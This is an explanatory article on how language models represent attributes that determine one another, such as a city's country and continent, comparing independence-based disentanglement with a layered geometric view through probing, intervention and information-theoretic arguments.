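# How neural networks represent attributes that determine one another, and whether those attributes should be separated

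## When one attribute determines another

Language models are neural networks that learn to predict text. In doing so, they learn many facts, such as that Paris is in France, that people there speak French, and that France is in Europe. Interpretability research tries to determine how networks represent such facts in their internal numbers. Much of this research studies one attribute at a time. An attribute is a property with several possible values, such as a city's country or continent. Researchers look for the part of the internal state that represents the attribute, then test their finding by changing that part and observing the output.

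Some attributes depend on others, which makes the method harder to apply. Suppose a researcher alters a model's internal state so that the model treats Paris as a city in Japan. If the model still places Paris in Europe, the edit was precise because it changed only the country, but the model now describes a Japanese city in Europe, and no such city exists. If the model places Paris in Asia instead, its description is consistent, but changing one attribute has also changed another. Researchers disagree about which outcome counts as success. The same problem arises with values and goals, which can also entail one another.

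### A function that runs one way

An attribute A determines an attribute B when the value of A leaves only one possible value for B. Davies and Russell, in *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy*, start from the form that this idea takes in database theory. F determines G if any two things that agree in F also agree in G:

F(x) = F(y) ⇒ G(x) = G(y), for all x and y.

In their example, a used car's make, model, design, engine, condition and year determine its value, so anyone who learns that one car is worth $3,500 can infer the price of another that matches it on all six. They don't need to know the price beforehand, which distinguishes determination from implication. The implication "If a city is in France, it is in Europe" names both values, whereas "A city's country determines its continent" relates whole attributes, so a person can believe it without knowing what continent Burkina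 Faso is on.

If country determines continent, then a function f assigns one continent to each country. For example, f(France) = Europe, f(Germany) = Europe and f(Japan) = Asia. The function has no inverse, because France and Germany both map to Europe. Three countries and two continents make six combinations, but only three of them can occur.

| | Europe | Asia |
|---|---|---|
| France | possible | impossible |
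| Germany | possible | impossible |
| Japan | impossible | possible |

Country determines continent but not the reverse, and this asymmetry also appears when someone edits one attribute and holds the other fixed. Changing France to Germany, or Germany to France, produces a valid combination because both countries are on the same continent. These are sibling edits. The other four changes of country are cross-branch edits, to or from Japan, and each produces an impossible combination if the continent stays fixed. Changing the continent while holding the country fixed always produces an impossible combination.

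The dependence also means that the continent adds no information once the country is known. If the three countries are equally common, specifying one takes log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. Of these, 0.918 bits specify the continent and the remaining 0.667 specify the country within it. Two independent attributes, one with three equally common values and the other with two, would take 2.585 bits to specify.

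The same pattern holds between concepts that people don't usually call attributes. If something is a dog, it must be an animal, but the reverse isn't true. The broader concept (Europe, animal) is the parent, and the narrower one that entails it (France, dog) is the child.

### Entailment, prediction and weak relation

Most of the experiments on this problem use cities, largely because of one benchmark (a standard set of test items for comparing methods), *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024). *RAVEL* includes 3,552 cities with six attributes each: country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude. Huang, Wu and colleagues chose attributes that are related in different ways, and they give a pair of attributes for each kind of relation.

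Country determines continent, but not the other way around. The benchmark has 158 countries and 6 continents, which make 948 pairs, but only about 158 of them can occur.

A city's time zone helps predict its country but does not determine it. A city on Central European Time is very likely to be in one of about two dozen countries, but it could be in either France or Germany. A rare combination of time zone and country is surprising but not impossible.

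Latitude and longitude have the weakest relation of the three pairs. Madrid, Ankara, Beijing and Philadelphia all lie near 40 degrees north, but their longitudes differ widely. The two attributes share the form of the answer, since both take numbers from the same range.

Combinations of attributes are logically impossible only when one attribute entails another, so only then is it impossible in principle to vary each attribute freely. A method could in principle separate time zone from country, so it has failed if it doesn't. It is less clear what would count as separating country from continent, because a country determines its continent.

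A city's country does not always determine its continent, since Russia and Turkey each lie on two. A dataset can make the country determine the continent by stipulation. The benchmark's city table lists Amursk, a Russian town at longitude 137 east, under Europe, and Ankara under Asia with the time zone "Europe/Istanbul". Huang and colleagues also focus on items for which the model's answers already match the table, which keeps some of these ambiguous cities out of the tests. Other dependencies are strong but not strict. Davies and Russell include "nationality determines language" among their everyday examples and acknowledge a few exceptions. An edit that produced a French-speaking city in Germany would therefore be odd but not contradictory.

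### Reading and changing an attribute inside a network

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every piece of the text. Llama2-7B, the small open model Huang and colleagues used in their tests, has 32 layers. Each of its activations has 4,096 numbers, so we can picture each one as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions.

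A direction in that space is a vector along which one can read or change a concept. One reads the concept by taking a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, and changes it by adding a multiple of the vector to the activation. The best-known example comes from older word representations, where the step from "man" to "woman" roughly equals the step from "king" to "queen". An attribute with many values usually needs several directions, which together span a subspace. Huang and colleagues tried subspaces of 32 to 2,048 dimensions for each attribute.

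The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks encode concepts as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counts 2 new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025, and shows how loosely people use it. Some models lay out the days of the week in a circle, which contradicts the strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature is a direction. The weak version, that some features are directions, is nearly impossible to refute. The accuracy of a linear reading also depends on which attribute researchers look for. In a network trained on moves from the board game Othello, linear readings of whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62 to 75% of the time. When researchers looked instead for "my piece" and "your piece", accuracy rose to 99%. The natural attribute for a person may not be the natural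 one for the network, and "continent" could be an example.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read an attribute from activations. On cities not used in training, Huang and colleagues' probes identified the right continent 96% of the time and the right country 78% of the time, with far more countries than continents to choose from. On cities used in training but placed in new sentences, the probes were right essentially every time, even for longitude. Accuracy for longitude was only 13% on new cities, so most of the probe's success on familiar ones must come from memorization. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual safeguard, a control task in which researchers give words random labels to measure how much a probe can memorize.

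When one attribute determines another, probing has a further problem that control tasks do not catch. A network might store only the country, with a separate direction for each one. A probe that adds the France and Germany readings will then detect "Europe" perfectly in the three-country world, although the network has no direction for Europe. If A determines B and each value of A has its own direction, a linear probe can detect a value of B by adding the readings for the values of A that imply it. A 96% score for continent is therefore good evidence that the information is present, but it does little to show that the network represents continent separately from country.

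Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder doesn't need labels. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active entries in a large dictionary. Each entry, or latent, has its own activation and its own direction. Huang and colleagues' version turned the 4,096 numbers into 16,384 latents, and a training penalty kept most of them inactive at any moment. The rebuilt activation never quite matches the original, so edits made through the dictionary introduce some error. The training doesn't mark any concept as broader than another, and the latent for a broad concept can fail to activate on some of the narrower concepts it covers, which is called absorption.

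To test whether a part of the activation matters to the output, researchers use the interchange intervention. They run the model on two inputs and replace part of one activation with the same part of the other. If P is the projection onto the subspace under test, the new activation is

h_new = h_Paris − P·h_Paris + P·h_Tokyo.

The part inside the subspace now comes from Tokyo, while the rest still comes from Paris. This is preferable to inserting an arbitrary number because the borrowed part is at least a value the network produces for some real input.

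Huang and colleagues' opening example applies this to the continent. After the swap, the model should complete "Paris is in the continent of" with "Asia" but still complete "Paris is in the country of" with "France". The second requirement is called isolation, and it means that changing one attribute's feature must not change the output for any other attribute. Together, the two correct answers describe a French city in Asia, which is one of the impossible cells in the table above. Huang and colleagues accept that two attributes may not be fully separable in a model, and they would treat that as a finding about how the model organises knowledge. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) still applies the isolation requirement, using the same benchmark to find a subspace that changes a city's language without changing the answers about its country, continent, time zone and coordinates.

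*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves, for a simple setting, that enough swaps of coordinates between natural activations will produce states that the network never reaches by itself. With unrelated attributes, this might be an occasional accident. With country and continent, a swap that meets the isolation demand is meant to produce a combination that no real city has, and it is hard to know what the network's output in such a state shows about how it normally works.

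### Readable information and used information

A probe shows that information is present in an activation, but not that later layers use it to produce the output. Lee and colleagues complain that the literature often confuses the presence of information with its use. They want every claim about a linear representation to specify the model, the location in the network, the feature and the data, and to state whether it is about how the representation is formed or how it is used.

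In *From Parameters to Answers*, Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model with 36 layers, questions such as which continent Kenya is in. They paired countries from different continents, took the difference between the two activations, and removed the part that tracked the continent, along with a part linked to choosing between listed items. The remaining direction identified which of the two countries the question had named, at every layer and for every test question. Deleting or reversing it harmed the answer more than random changes of the same size did, but only at layers 28 to 36.

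Even at layer 32, where the effect peaked, deletion left all 96 answers correct, though by smaller margins. Reversal made the model favour the other country's continent on 15 of the 96 questions, and replacing the whole activation did so on all of them. The continent emerged gradually across layers. At layer 21, the activation was closer to the right continent than to the paired one on 70% of questions, compared with 50% expected by chance, and this reached 100% only at layer 33. In this model, a probe at an early layer would therefore find a good country direction, but removing it there would have no detectable effect on the continent. Wei and colleagues tested Llama and Gemma models with a different form of question and found no common pattern in the timing across layers, so these layer numbers cannot be assumed to apply to other models.

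In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) also found a gap between reading an attribute and changing it. They could read an organism's parent category from Qwen3 14B with 80% accuracy, but edits along the same directions succeeded 12% of the time. Conversely, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image networks that count objects, swapping some middle-layer activations flips the count, although probes recover little about the count from them.

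### Three views of a faithful representation

On the independence view, country and continent should each have a part of the representation that can change while the other stays fixed. The representation can then express all six pairs of country and continent. If someone edits the model to put Paris in Japan, it should still give Europe as Paris's continent until the continent is edited too.

The layered view treats a child concept as its parent plus a difference. France, for example, is Europe plus whatever distinguishes France from other European countries. Sakata and colleagues summarise earlier work that found this kind of geometry, with the direction for a broad concept perpendicular to the directions that distinguish its children. In this view, changing Paris's country from France to Japan replaces the European part as well as the French part, so the continent also changes.

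In the rule view, the network computes the continent from the country. Changing Paris's country to Japan therefore changes its continent to Asia, as in the layered view, provided the edit happens before the rule applies. The two views differ when someone changes only the continent from Europe to Asia. In a layered representation, that edit leaves Asia plus a French remainder, which matches no country. Under a rule, the country is still France, and applying the rule again would change the continent back to Europe.

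Experiments can check points on which these views disagree, at least in the small open models that most of the studies use. They can check whether the layered geometry comes from training or from the way researchers measure it, what a trained model loses when country and continent are forced apart, and whether sparse autoencoders leave gaps in broad concepts because they ignore the link between parent and child. The most direct test, suggested by the Paris example, is to edit the country and see whether the continent changes too.

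## The view that every attribute should have its own independent feature

The independence view comes from research on separating attributes in this way, usually called disentanglement. Most of it uses image networks and synthetic pictures, in which a program draws an object in every combination of shape, colour, size and position. Interpretability researchers adopted the same goal for language models, and often also assumed that attributes are independent. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) note in *From Isolation to Entanglement* that researchers usually judge each feature on its own. In their tests with sentiment, domain, voice and tense, most features responded to only one concept, but steering with a feature often changed several concepts.

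### What separate features would allow

The main argument for separate features is that they let a model handle combinations of attributes it never saw in training, which it has to do because no training set covers them all. Six attributes with ten values each have only 60 values in total but form a million combinations, and a model that learns the 60 values separately can represent every combination.

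Separate features would also give precise control, because editing one would change only that attribute. Monitoring would be simpler too, because someone checking whether a model is treating a city as Japanese could watch only the country feature.

The argument is stronger for language, because people write about things that aren't true. A model must be able to follow a story in which Paris is in Japan. It must also be able to classify the sentence "Japan is in Europe" as false, which seems to require representing Japan and Europe together.

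Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, formalize the argument about new combinations. They assume that a linear classifier trained to read attributes from some combinations works on all the others, and that retraining it on a different permitted set of combinations doesn't change its predictions. For attributes with two values each, they prove that every activation must then be a sum of one vector per attribute, and that the step that changes one attribute must be perpendicular to the step that changes any other. In image models from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families, such sums explained about 40 to 60% of the relevant variation, compared with 12 to 42% for a random baseline. Models that fitted the pattern better were more accurate on unseen combinations.

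The theorem assumes that every combination exists. The training set must contain either more than half of all combinations, or a starting example plus, for each attribute, an example that differs from it only in that attribute. If the only countries are France and Japan and the only continents are Europe and Asia, there are four combinations. More than half would be at least three, but only two occur. If the starting example is a French city in Europe, the other examples would have to be a Japanese city in Europe and a French city in Asia, and neither exists. The theorem is a good reason to separate colour from shape, but it doesn't apply to country and continent.

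### Two definitions of disentanglement

Informally, a representation is disentangled if changing one attribute changes one part of it and nothing else. Earlier work mostly made this precise through statistical independence. If z₁ to z_k are the parts of the representation, their joint probability must be the product of their separate probabilities:

p(z₁, …, z_k) = p(z₁) · … · p(z_k).

Knowing one part then gives no information about any other. *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (2024) still defines disentanglement in this way.

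Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, proposed a definition based on transformations instead. In their example, an object on a grid can move horizontally, move vertically or change colour, and each of these changes leaves the other two properties alone. A representation is disentangled if it splits into parts in the same way, so that each kind of transformation acts on its own part. For two kinds of transformation, g₁ and g₂, and two parts, v₁ and v₂, this means

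(g₁, g₂) · (v₁, v₂) = (g₁ · v₁, g₂ · v₂).

It doesn't matter how often each colour occurs at each position, so this definition tolerates correlations that the statistical one rules out.

The definition applies only if the transformations can be separated. Higgins and colleagues give three-dimensional rotation as a case where they can't. Turning an object 90 degrees about one axis and then about another gives a different result from making the same turns in the opposite order, so no representation can disentangle rotations about the three axes.

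Country and continent also fail the test, but for a different reason. A sibling edit changes the country alone, but no transformation changes the continent alone, so a separate continent part would have no corresponding transformation. The symmetry-based definition therefore does not support requiring independent country and continent features. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) characterises attributes by their effects on the observed data and does not require them to be statistically independent, but it also assumes that each attribute can vary freely around any given point.

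### Finding independent attributes without labels

Even when attributes are independent, data alone may not reveal them. Suppose two independent attributes follow bell curves of the same width. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new quantities that each mix both attributes, but are also independent and also follow bell curves. No method can identify the original pair from the data alone. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that infinitely many such mixtures exist for any set of independent continuous attributes. Without labels, a method can therefore succeed only with assumptions about the model and the data.

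Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image datasets. The random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no way to identify the well-disentangled models without labels. They did not find that disentangled models needed fewer examples to learn later tasks, although this was one of the promised benefits.

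Later work added information or assumptions. Some researchers trained on pairs of images that differ in only a few attributes, and others proved that attributes can be recovered for restricted kinds of model. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) recommends following training with independent component analysis, a standard method for unmixing signals. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) proves that, for a restricted class of models, observations alone can reveal categorical attributes, but not their order or the names of their values.

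*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) gives another such guarantee, but it does not hold in general when attributes depend on one another. The paper uses positions on a field as an example. If all positions are equally likely, requiring the attributes to be independent is a reason to choose horizontal and vertical coordinates. Without that requirement, distance and angle describe the positions just as well.

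These results matter less for cities, because researchers already have labels for country and continent. Labels don't remove the dependence between the two attributes, which is a separate problem.

### Why the two features must share information

Let C be a city's country and K its continent, with K = f(C). Their mutual information, I(C; K), measures in bits how much one reveals about the other. It equals the uncertainty about the continent, H(K), minus the uncertainty that remains once the country is known. Since the country settles the continent, nothing remains:

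I(C; K) = H(K) − H(K | C) = H(K) − 0 = H(K).

Now take any feature U from which one can recover the country, and any feature V from which one can recover the continent. Reading a value off a feature can lose information but not add any, so U and V share at least as much information as C and K do:

I(U; V) ≥ I(C; K) = H(K).

Independent features share zero bits of information, so U and V can be independent only if every city is on the same continent. With three equally common countries, H(K) = ⅔ log₂(3/2) + ⅓ log₂ 3 ≈ 0.918 bits, as in the previous section.

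Counting cities leads to the same conclusion. The country feature indicates Japan for a third of cities, and the continent feature indicates Europe for two-thirds. If the features were independent, they would indicate Japan and Europe together for two-ninths of cities, but they never do.

No training method or larger network can avoid this. A network can omit the continent feature, encode one of the attributes incompletely, or have features that depend on each other. Omitting a feature may be harmless. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a circuit whose temperature, resistance, current and voltage can be measured separately but can't all be varied separately. Temperature fixes the resistance, and resistance and current together fix the voltage. A representation of temperature and current alone therefore loses no information, just as a network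 that stores only a city's country loses no information about the city's continent. A representation of all four circuit variables is also correct, and Joshi and colleagues conclude that the right choice depends on what the representation is for.

Joshi and colleagues also show that common disentanglement scores can mislead when attributes are related. The mean correlation coefficient approaches its maximum even for thoroughly mixed features if the attributes are correlated strongly enough. DCI-D falls below its maximum for a perfect representation when one attribute determines another. Their analysis covers continuous attributes, not categories such as countries, but it is a reason for caution about the scores below.

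### Attributes that usually go together

Most relaxations of independence are meant for attributes that are correlated but can still vary separately. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) uses foot length and body height as an example. Tall people tend to have long feet, but one can imagine a person's feet growing while their height stays the same. A model that merged the two into a single "size" feature would do well on its training data but badly on people with unusual proportions.

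Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 models on synthetic images, most of them with a deliberate correlation between two attributes. In one dataset, larger objects tended to appear at larger viewing angles. The entanglement score for size and angle was 0.08 without the correlation and 0.38 at the strongest correlation, where the median for uncorrelated pairs was 0.09. In the strongly correlated cases, one number in the representation typically followed the common combinations, from small objects at small angles to large objects at large ones, and another followed deviations from that pattern.

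They also explained this with a proof for smoothly varying attributes. A model that treats its features as independent can match correlated data exactly only by mixing the attributes. A disentangled model of this type would generate combinations that are rare or absent in the data, and so fit the data less well.

A correction based on labels for only 100 images reduced the entanglement score from 0.38 to 0.17. Training on pairs of images that differed in a single attribute worked better, often giving perfect disentanglement scores even when the attributes were strongly correlated.

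Neither paired examples nor labels can make country and continent independent. Cities on different continents are also in different countries, so half of the necessary pairs, those that differ only in continent, don't exist. Labels would let a researcher assign country to one feature and continent to another, but the two features would still share 0.918 bits of information.

Träuble and colleagues' results also weaken the claim that new combinations require a separate feature for each attribute. One model that mixed size and angle could still reconstruct images with combinations it had never seen. Its representations of these images extended the regular grid formed by those of the training images, but the grid was tilted, so no single number stood for size or angle. This is compatible with Uselis and colleagues' theorem, which concerns directions and doesn't require each attribute to have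 its own number.

### Requiring only that every combination is possible

A weaker condition allows attributes to be correlated as long as no combination is impossible. The support of a distribution is the set of combinations that can occur, and it factorises if it contains every combination of the individual values:

supp(z₁, …, z_k) = supp(z₁) × … × supp(z_k).

Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, illustrate this with photographs of animals. Cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand, so animal and background are strongly correlated, but a cow can stand on sand. Wang and Jordan (2021), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, derived the same condition from causal assumptions. They proved that every combination of values must be possible if the features don't causally affect one another and their common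 causes never rule out any value.

Roth and colleagues turned the condition into a training penalty that measures how far the model's representations are from covering every combination of values for each pair of features. On one set of synthetic images, adding the penalty to a standard method raised the median DCI-D score from 70.7 to 91.2 out of 100. When one attribute was correlated with all the others during training, the penalty raised the score from 38.0 to 63.5, a substantial improvement, though the strong correlation still lowered the score.

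Country and continent don't meet the condition, because only three of the six possible combinations occur. Roth and colleagues check attributes two at a time, which doesn't help when the missing combinations involve only two attributes. Wang and Jordan's score for such gaps is zero for a disentangled representation. Numbering the three countries 0, 0.5 and 1 and the two continents 0 and 1 gives a score of 0.5 or 1, depending on the order of the countries.

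Choosing different features doesn't help either. Suppose two features together identify the country and contain nothing else, and every combination of their values occurs. Multiplying the number of values each feature has must then give three, the number of countries. Since three is prime, one of the features has only one value and carries no information.

Rare exceptions can also change whether the condition is met, which matters for models trained on text that includes fiction and mistakes. If one text in a hundred gave the wrong continent for a city's country, all six country-continent pairs would occur and the support would factorise. But features that fully encoded the country and the stated continent would still share 0.84 bits, almost as much as before.

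### Changing the features or the standard

Another option is to encode the continent and a position within it. France becomes (Europe, 1), Germany (Europe, 2) and Japan (Asia, 1). Only one of the four combinations, (Asia, 2), is now missing, and the shared information falls from 0.918 to 0.252 bits. Adding a second Asian country would fill the gap, and if all four countries were equally common, continent and position would be independent. Giving each Japanese city position 1 or 2 at random would also make them independent without a fourth country, but the position would then mean nothing in Asia.

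This code achieves independence by giving up the country feature. Position 1 means France in Europe and Japan in Asia, so changing the continent of a French city turns it into a Japanese one. Continent can vary independently of position, but not of country. The code also can't express "Japan is in Europe", and being able to express such combinations was one of the reasons for wanting independent features.

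Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, keep a feature for each attribute but relax the requirement that the features be independent. They point out that when two attributes depend on each other, a feature that fully encodes one must carry some information about the other. They therefore require each feature to be sufficient, so that it contains everything about its own attribute, and minimal, so that it gives no further information about the input once that attribute is known.

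A feature that records only the country and another that records only the continent meet this standard, even though they share 0.918 bits of information. If someone already knows that a city is in Japan, the country feature adds nothing about the continent, and if they know only that it is in Asia, the continent feature adds nothing about the country. But the standard concerns only the information that features carry in the data, so it doesn't settle what should happen to the continent when someone edits the country.

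### Changing attributes separately

Defenders of the independence view can reply that statistical independence was never the point, and that what matters is whether one can intervene on each attribute separately. Wang and Jordan adopt a definition of this kind. For each feature Z_j, they require

P(Z_j | do(Z_₋j = z)) = P(Z_j),

where Z_₋j stands for all the other features and "do" means setting their values from outside, as opposed to observing them. An animal's genes may affect both its fur colour and its number of legs, which makes the two correlated, but dyeing the fur doesn't change the legs. Shared information between features is therefore no objection. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (2022) adds that data from interventions can help to identify attributes that depend on each other.

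Researchers can set a network's features to any values, including combinations that no real city has. Country and continent features could therefore be separately adjustable even though the attributes are not independent. Only experiments that edit these features in trained models can show whether they can be adjusted separately.

Country and continent can even be separated in the world. If Japan annexed Paris, Paris would be a Japanese city in Europe. On this account, a city's location affects both its country and its continent, and neither attribute causes the other. Wang and Jordan's theorem doesn't refute this account, because it assumes that common causes never rule out any value, and location does rule some out. The missing combinations then reflect present borders and don't prove that the attributes are entangled.

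"Paris is in Japan" could mean that Japan annexed Paris or that the city was moved to Japan. Paris would still be in Europe in the first case, but it would be in Asia in the second. An edit that changes only the country therefore gives the right continent only in the first case.

The reply is much weaker when the entailment comes from the meanings of the concepts. Wang and Jordan count "the animal is a rabbit" and "the background is the sea" as entangled because rabbits can't swim, so one feature limits the values of the other. The link between being a dog and being an animal is even stricter. Although borders can change, a dog can't stop being an animal and still be a dog.

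## The view that a narrower attribute adds to a broader one

In the layered view, a child concept is its parent plus a difference, so this kind of dependence is part of the geometry. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a mathematical theory in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. The theory covers the last step of a language model, which converts the final activation into a probability for each possible next word.

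### From vectors to next-word probabilities

A language model's vocabulary consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model stores a fixed vector γ(y) for each token y, and the text so far, x, produces an activation λ(x) at the final layer. To score a token, the model multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, which gives their inner product. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

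P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x)·γ(y′)), where the sum runs over all tokens y′.

The odds between two tokens depend only on the difference between their scores. If "France" scores 2 points more than "Japan", it is e², or about 7.4, times as likely, whatever the other scores are. Adding a vector v to the activation changes the score of each token y by v·γ(y), so the effect on the odds between two tokens depends only on the difference between their inner products with v.

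### Choosing what counts as perpendicular

According to the layered view, certain vectors are perpendicular, meaning their inner product is zero. But training doesn't determine the angles between token vectors. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, pointed out that one can transform all the token vectors with any invertible matrix, apply a compensating change to the activations, and get the same probabilities. For example, one could multiply the first entry of every token vector by 10 and divide the first entry of every activation by 10. The scores would stay the same, but the token vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), which were perpendicular, would become (10, 1) and (10, −1), which are about 11 degrees apart.

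Angles are therefore meaningful only after one chooses an inner product on other grounds. Park and colleagues chose one that makes two concepts perpendicular if they are causally separable, meaning that they can vary independently. Language and sex are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. Switching from English to French and from English to Russian are not, because a word can't be switched to both languages at once. With this inner product, the vector used to read a concept is also the vector used to change it, which isn't true in general.

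To find the inner product, they assumed that separable concepts are unrelated across the vocabulary. Learning that a randomly chosen word is French, for instance, reveals little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This assumption leads to a standard transformation called whitening:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) · (γ(y) − E[γ]).

Here E[γ] is the average token vector, and Cov(γ) measures how the vectors' entries vary together. Whitening moves the average to zero and rescales the space so that the vocabulary varies equally in every direction. Whitening is one of many possible choices, because the assumption leaves one free number per dimension. Park and colleagues had no principle for choosing these numbers and set them all to 1.

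Country and continent are not causally separable, since most of their combinations don't exist. The 2023 theory therefore doesn't specify what angle their representations should form, but the 2024 theory does.

### A feature with a length

In the 2024 theory, "is an animal" is a feature that each token either has or lacks. One feature is narrower than another if every token that has the first also has the second. Every mammal token, such as "dog" or "cat", is also an animal token, so "mammal" is narrower than "animal".

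A vector represents a feature if adding it to the activation makes the feature more likely without affecting any concept that is causally separable from the feature, or any choice among things that all have the feature. Park and colleagues argue, for example, that if adding the vector for "animal" also favoured mammals over birds, the vector would represent a mixture of "animal" and "mammal".

Suppose a model gives France a probability of 50%, Germany 25% and Japan 25%. Adding some multiple of the Europe vector might triple the weight of both European countries, which changes the probabilities to 60%, 30% and 10%. France is still twice as likely as Germany, so the edit meets the layered view's condition, even though Japan's probability falls by more than half. This condition is weaker than isolation, which would require all three probabilities to stay the same when the continent changes,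 because it only requires the relative probabilities of countries within a continent to stay the same.

The condition also gives each feature a length. Adding α times the animal vector multiplies the odds of "dog" against "cat" by

exp(α · ℓ_animal · (g(dog) − g(cat))).

The odds stay the same only if both tokens have the same inner product with the animal vector. This applies to every pair of animal tokens, and also to every pair of tokens that aren't animals, so only two values are possible. One can choose the origin of the space to make the value zero for tokens that aren't animals. If u is a vector of length 1 in the animal direction, then

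u·g(y) = b if y is an animal, and 0 if it is not.

Park and colleagues use b for the length of the animal vector, so ℓ_animal = b·u. A vector's animal reading is its inner product with ℓ_animal, and every animal token has a reading of b². They don't expect a trained model to satisfy this exactly, but they expect the readings to cluster closely around the two values.

Features can be added and subtracted if they have lengths as well as directions. Subtracting "mammal" from "bird" then gives a vector that represents the contrast between the two. If each were only a direction, the difference would have no definite meaning, because it would depend on the length chosen for each.

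### Categories as shapes

A category such as {mammal, bird, fish} has one vector for each value. Park and colleagues represent the category as the polytope with these vectors as its corners. A polytope is a polygon or polyhedron generalised to any number of dimensions. Any set of features has such a polytope, even an arbitrary set such as {dog, sandwich, running}.

The vectors for the values of a natural category should form a simplex, which is a shape with one more corner than it has dimensions, such as a triangle or a tetrahedron. If the vectors for mammal, bird and fish were all on one line, no step along that line could make fish more likely without changing the odds between mammal and bird. If they form a triangle, a step towards fish at right angles to the side joining mammal and bird leaves those odds unchanged. Park and colleagues extend this argument to any number of values, provided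 that the model can produce every possible set of probabilities for them.

The 158 countries in the *RAVEL* benchmark would therefore need 157 dimensions as a single simplex. Grouping them by continent also takes 157. The six continents need 5 dimensions, and the countries within each continent need one fewer than their number, or 152 in total. Gemma-2B, the small open model on which Park and colleagues mainly tested the theory, has 2,048 dimensions.

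### Why the parent is perpendicular to differences between its children

The central results of the theory concern the angle between a parent and the differences below it:

ℓ_animal · (ℓ_bird − ℓ_animal) = 0

ℓ_animal · (ℓ_fish − ℓ_bird) = 0

The first equation means that the animal vector is perpendicular to the vector added to it to get the bird vector. The second means that the animal vector is also perpendicular to the difference between the bird and fish vectors.

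The step from bird to fish raises the scores of fish tokens, lowers the scores of bird tokens and leaves all other scores unchanged. It therefore represents a choice among animals, which the animal vector must not affect. If the step and the animal vector weren't perpendicular, adding the animal vector would also move the activation towards fish or bird. Because an inner product is the same in either order, the step from bird to fish also leaves the animal reading unchanged.

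The equation for parent and child has a similar explanation. The bird vector minus the animal vector separates birds from other animals and ignores everything else. Separating birds from other animals is also a choice among animals, so the animal vector must be perpendicular to this difference. Both arguments depend on the special inner product because they use the same vector to change a concept and to read it.

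Two more results follow. A step between parents, such as from plant to animal, is perpendicular to a step between children of one of them, such as from bird to fish. In a chain of concepts, each step down is perpendicular to the step before it, so the dog vector splits into perpendicular parts:

ℓ_dog = ℓ_animal + (ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) + (ℓ_dog − ℓ_mammal).

By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length of the dog vector is the sum of the squared lengths of its parts. A narrower concept therefore has a longer vector than the broader concepts above it.

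### Three countries in four dimensions

To see what this means for editing, suppose Europe is the vector (2, 0, 0, 0) and Asia is (0, 2, 0, 0). Each country's vector is its continent's vector plus a part of its own, which is in the third entry for European countries and the fourth for Asian ones. The table gives each vector's reading for the two continents and the three countries.

| Vector | Europe | Asia | France | Germany | Japan |
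|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France (2, 0, 1, 0) | 4 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Germany (2, 0, −1, 0) | 4 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Japan (0, 2, 0, 1) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| France with its continent part swapped (0, 2, 1, 0) | 0 | 4 | 1 | −1 | 4 |

Changing France to Germany adds (0, 0, −2, 0), which is perpendicular to the Europe vector, so the Europe reading stays at 4. Changing France to Japan adds (−2, 2, −1, 1), which lowers the Europe reading from 4 to 0 and raises the Asia reading from 0 to 4. Under the layered view, sibling edits are therefore isolated, but cross-branch edits are not. Someone who holds this view would not count the change of continent as a side effect, because the continent is part of the Japan vector.

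Swapping only the continent part of France gives (0, 2, 1, 0), which doesn't represent any country because the French part has its own dimension, which no Asian country uses. The same swap produced Japan in the previous section's code of continent and position.

The geometry doesn't determine which country a model would name in this state. In the table, the altered vector has a reading of 4 for Japan and 1 for France, so the model would be more likely to name Japan. If the country parts were twice as long, both readings would be 4.

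Doubling the country parts to length 2 would also make the example fit the theory exactly. A French token should have a Germany reading of zero, but in the table it is 3. Doubling would make it zero, and the other conclusions about edits would still hold. But France and Germany would then be perpendicular, whereas Park and colleagues predict that siblings have similar vectors because they share their parent's vector. In the table, France and Germany are similar, with a cosine of 0.6. At least in this example, that similarity depends on the length rule holding only approximately.

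The France and Europe vectors are even closer, with a cosine of 0.89. Separate latents for "France" and "Europe" would therefore overlap heavily, so Park and colleagues suggest training sparse autoencoders to represent broader attributes and what each narrower attribute adds to them.

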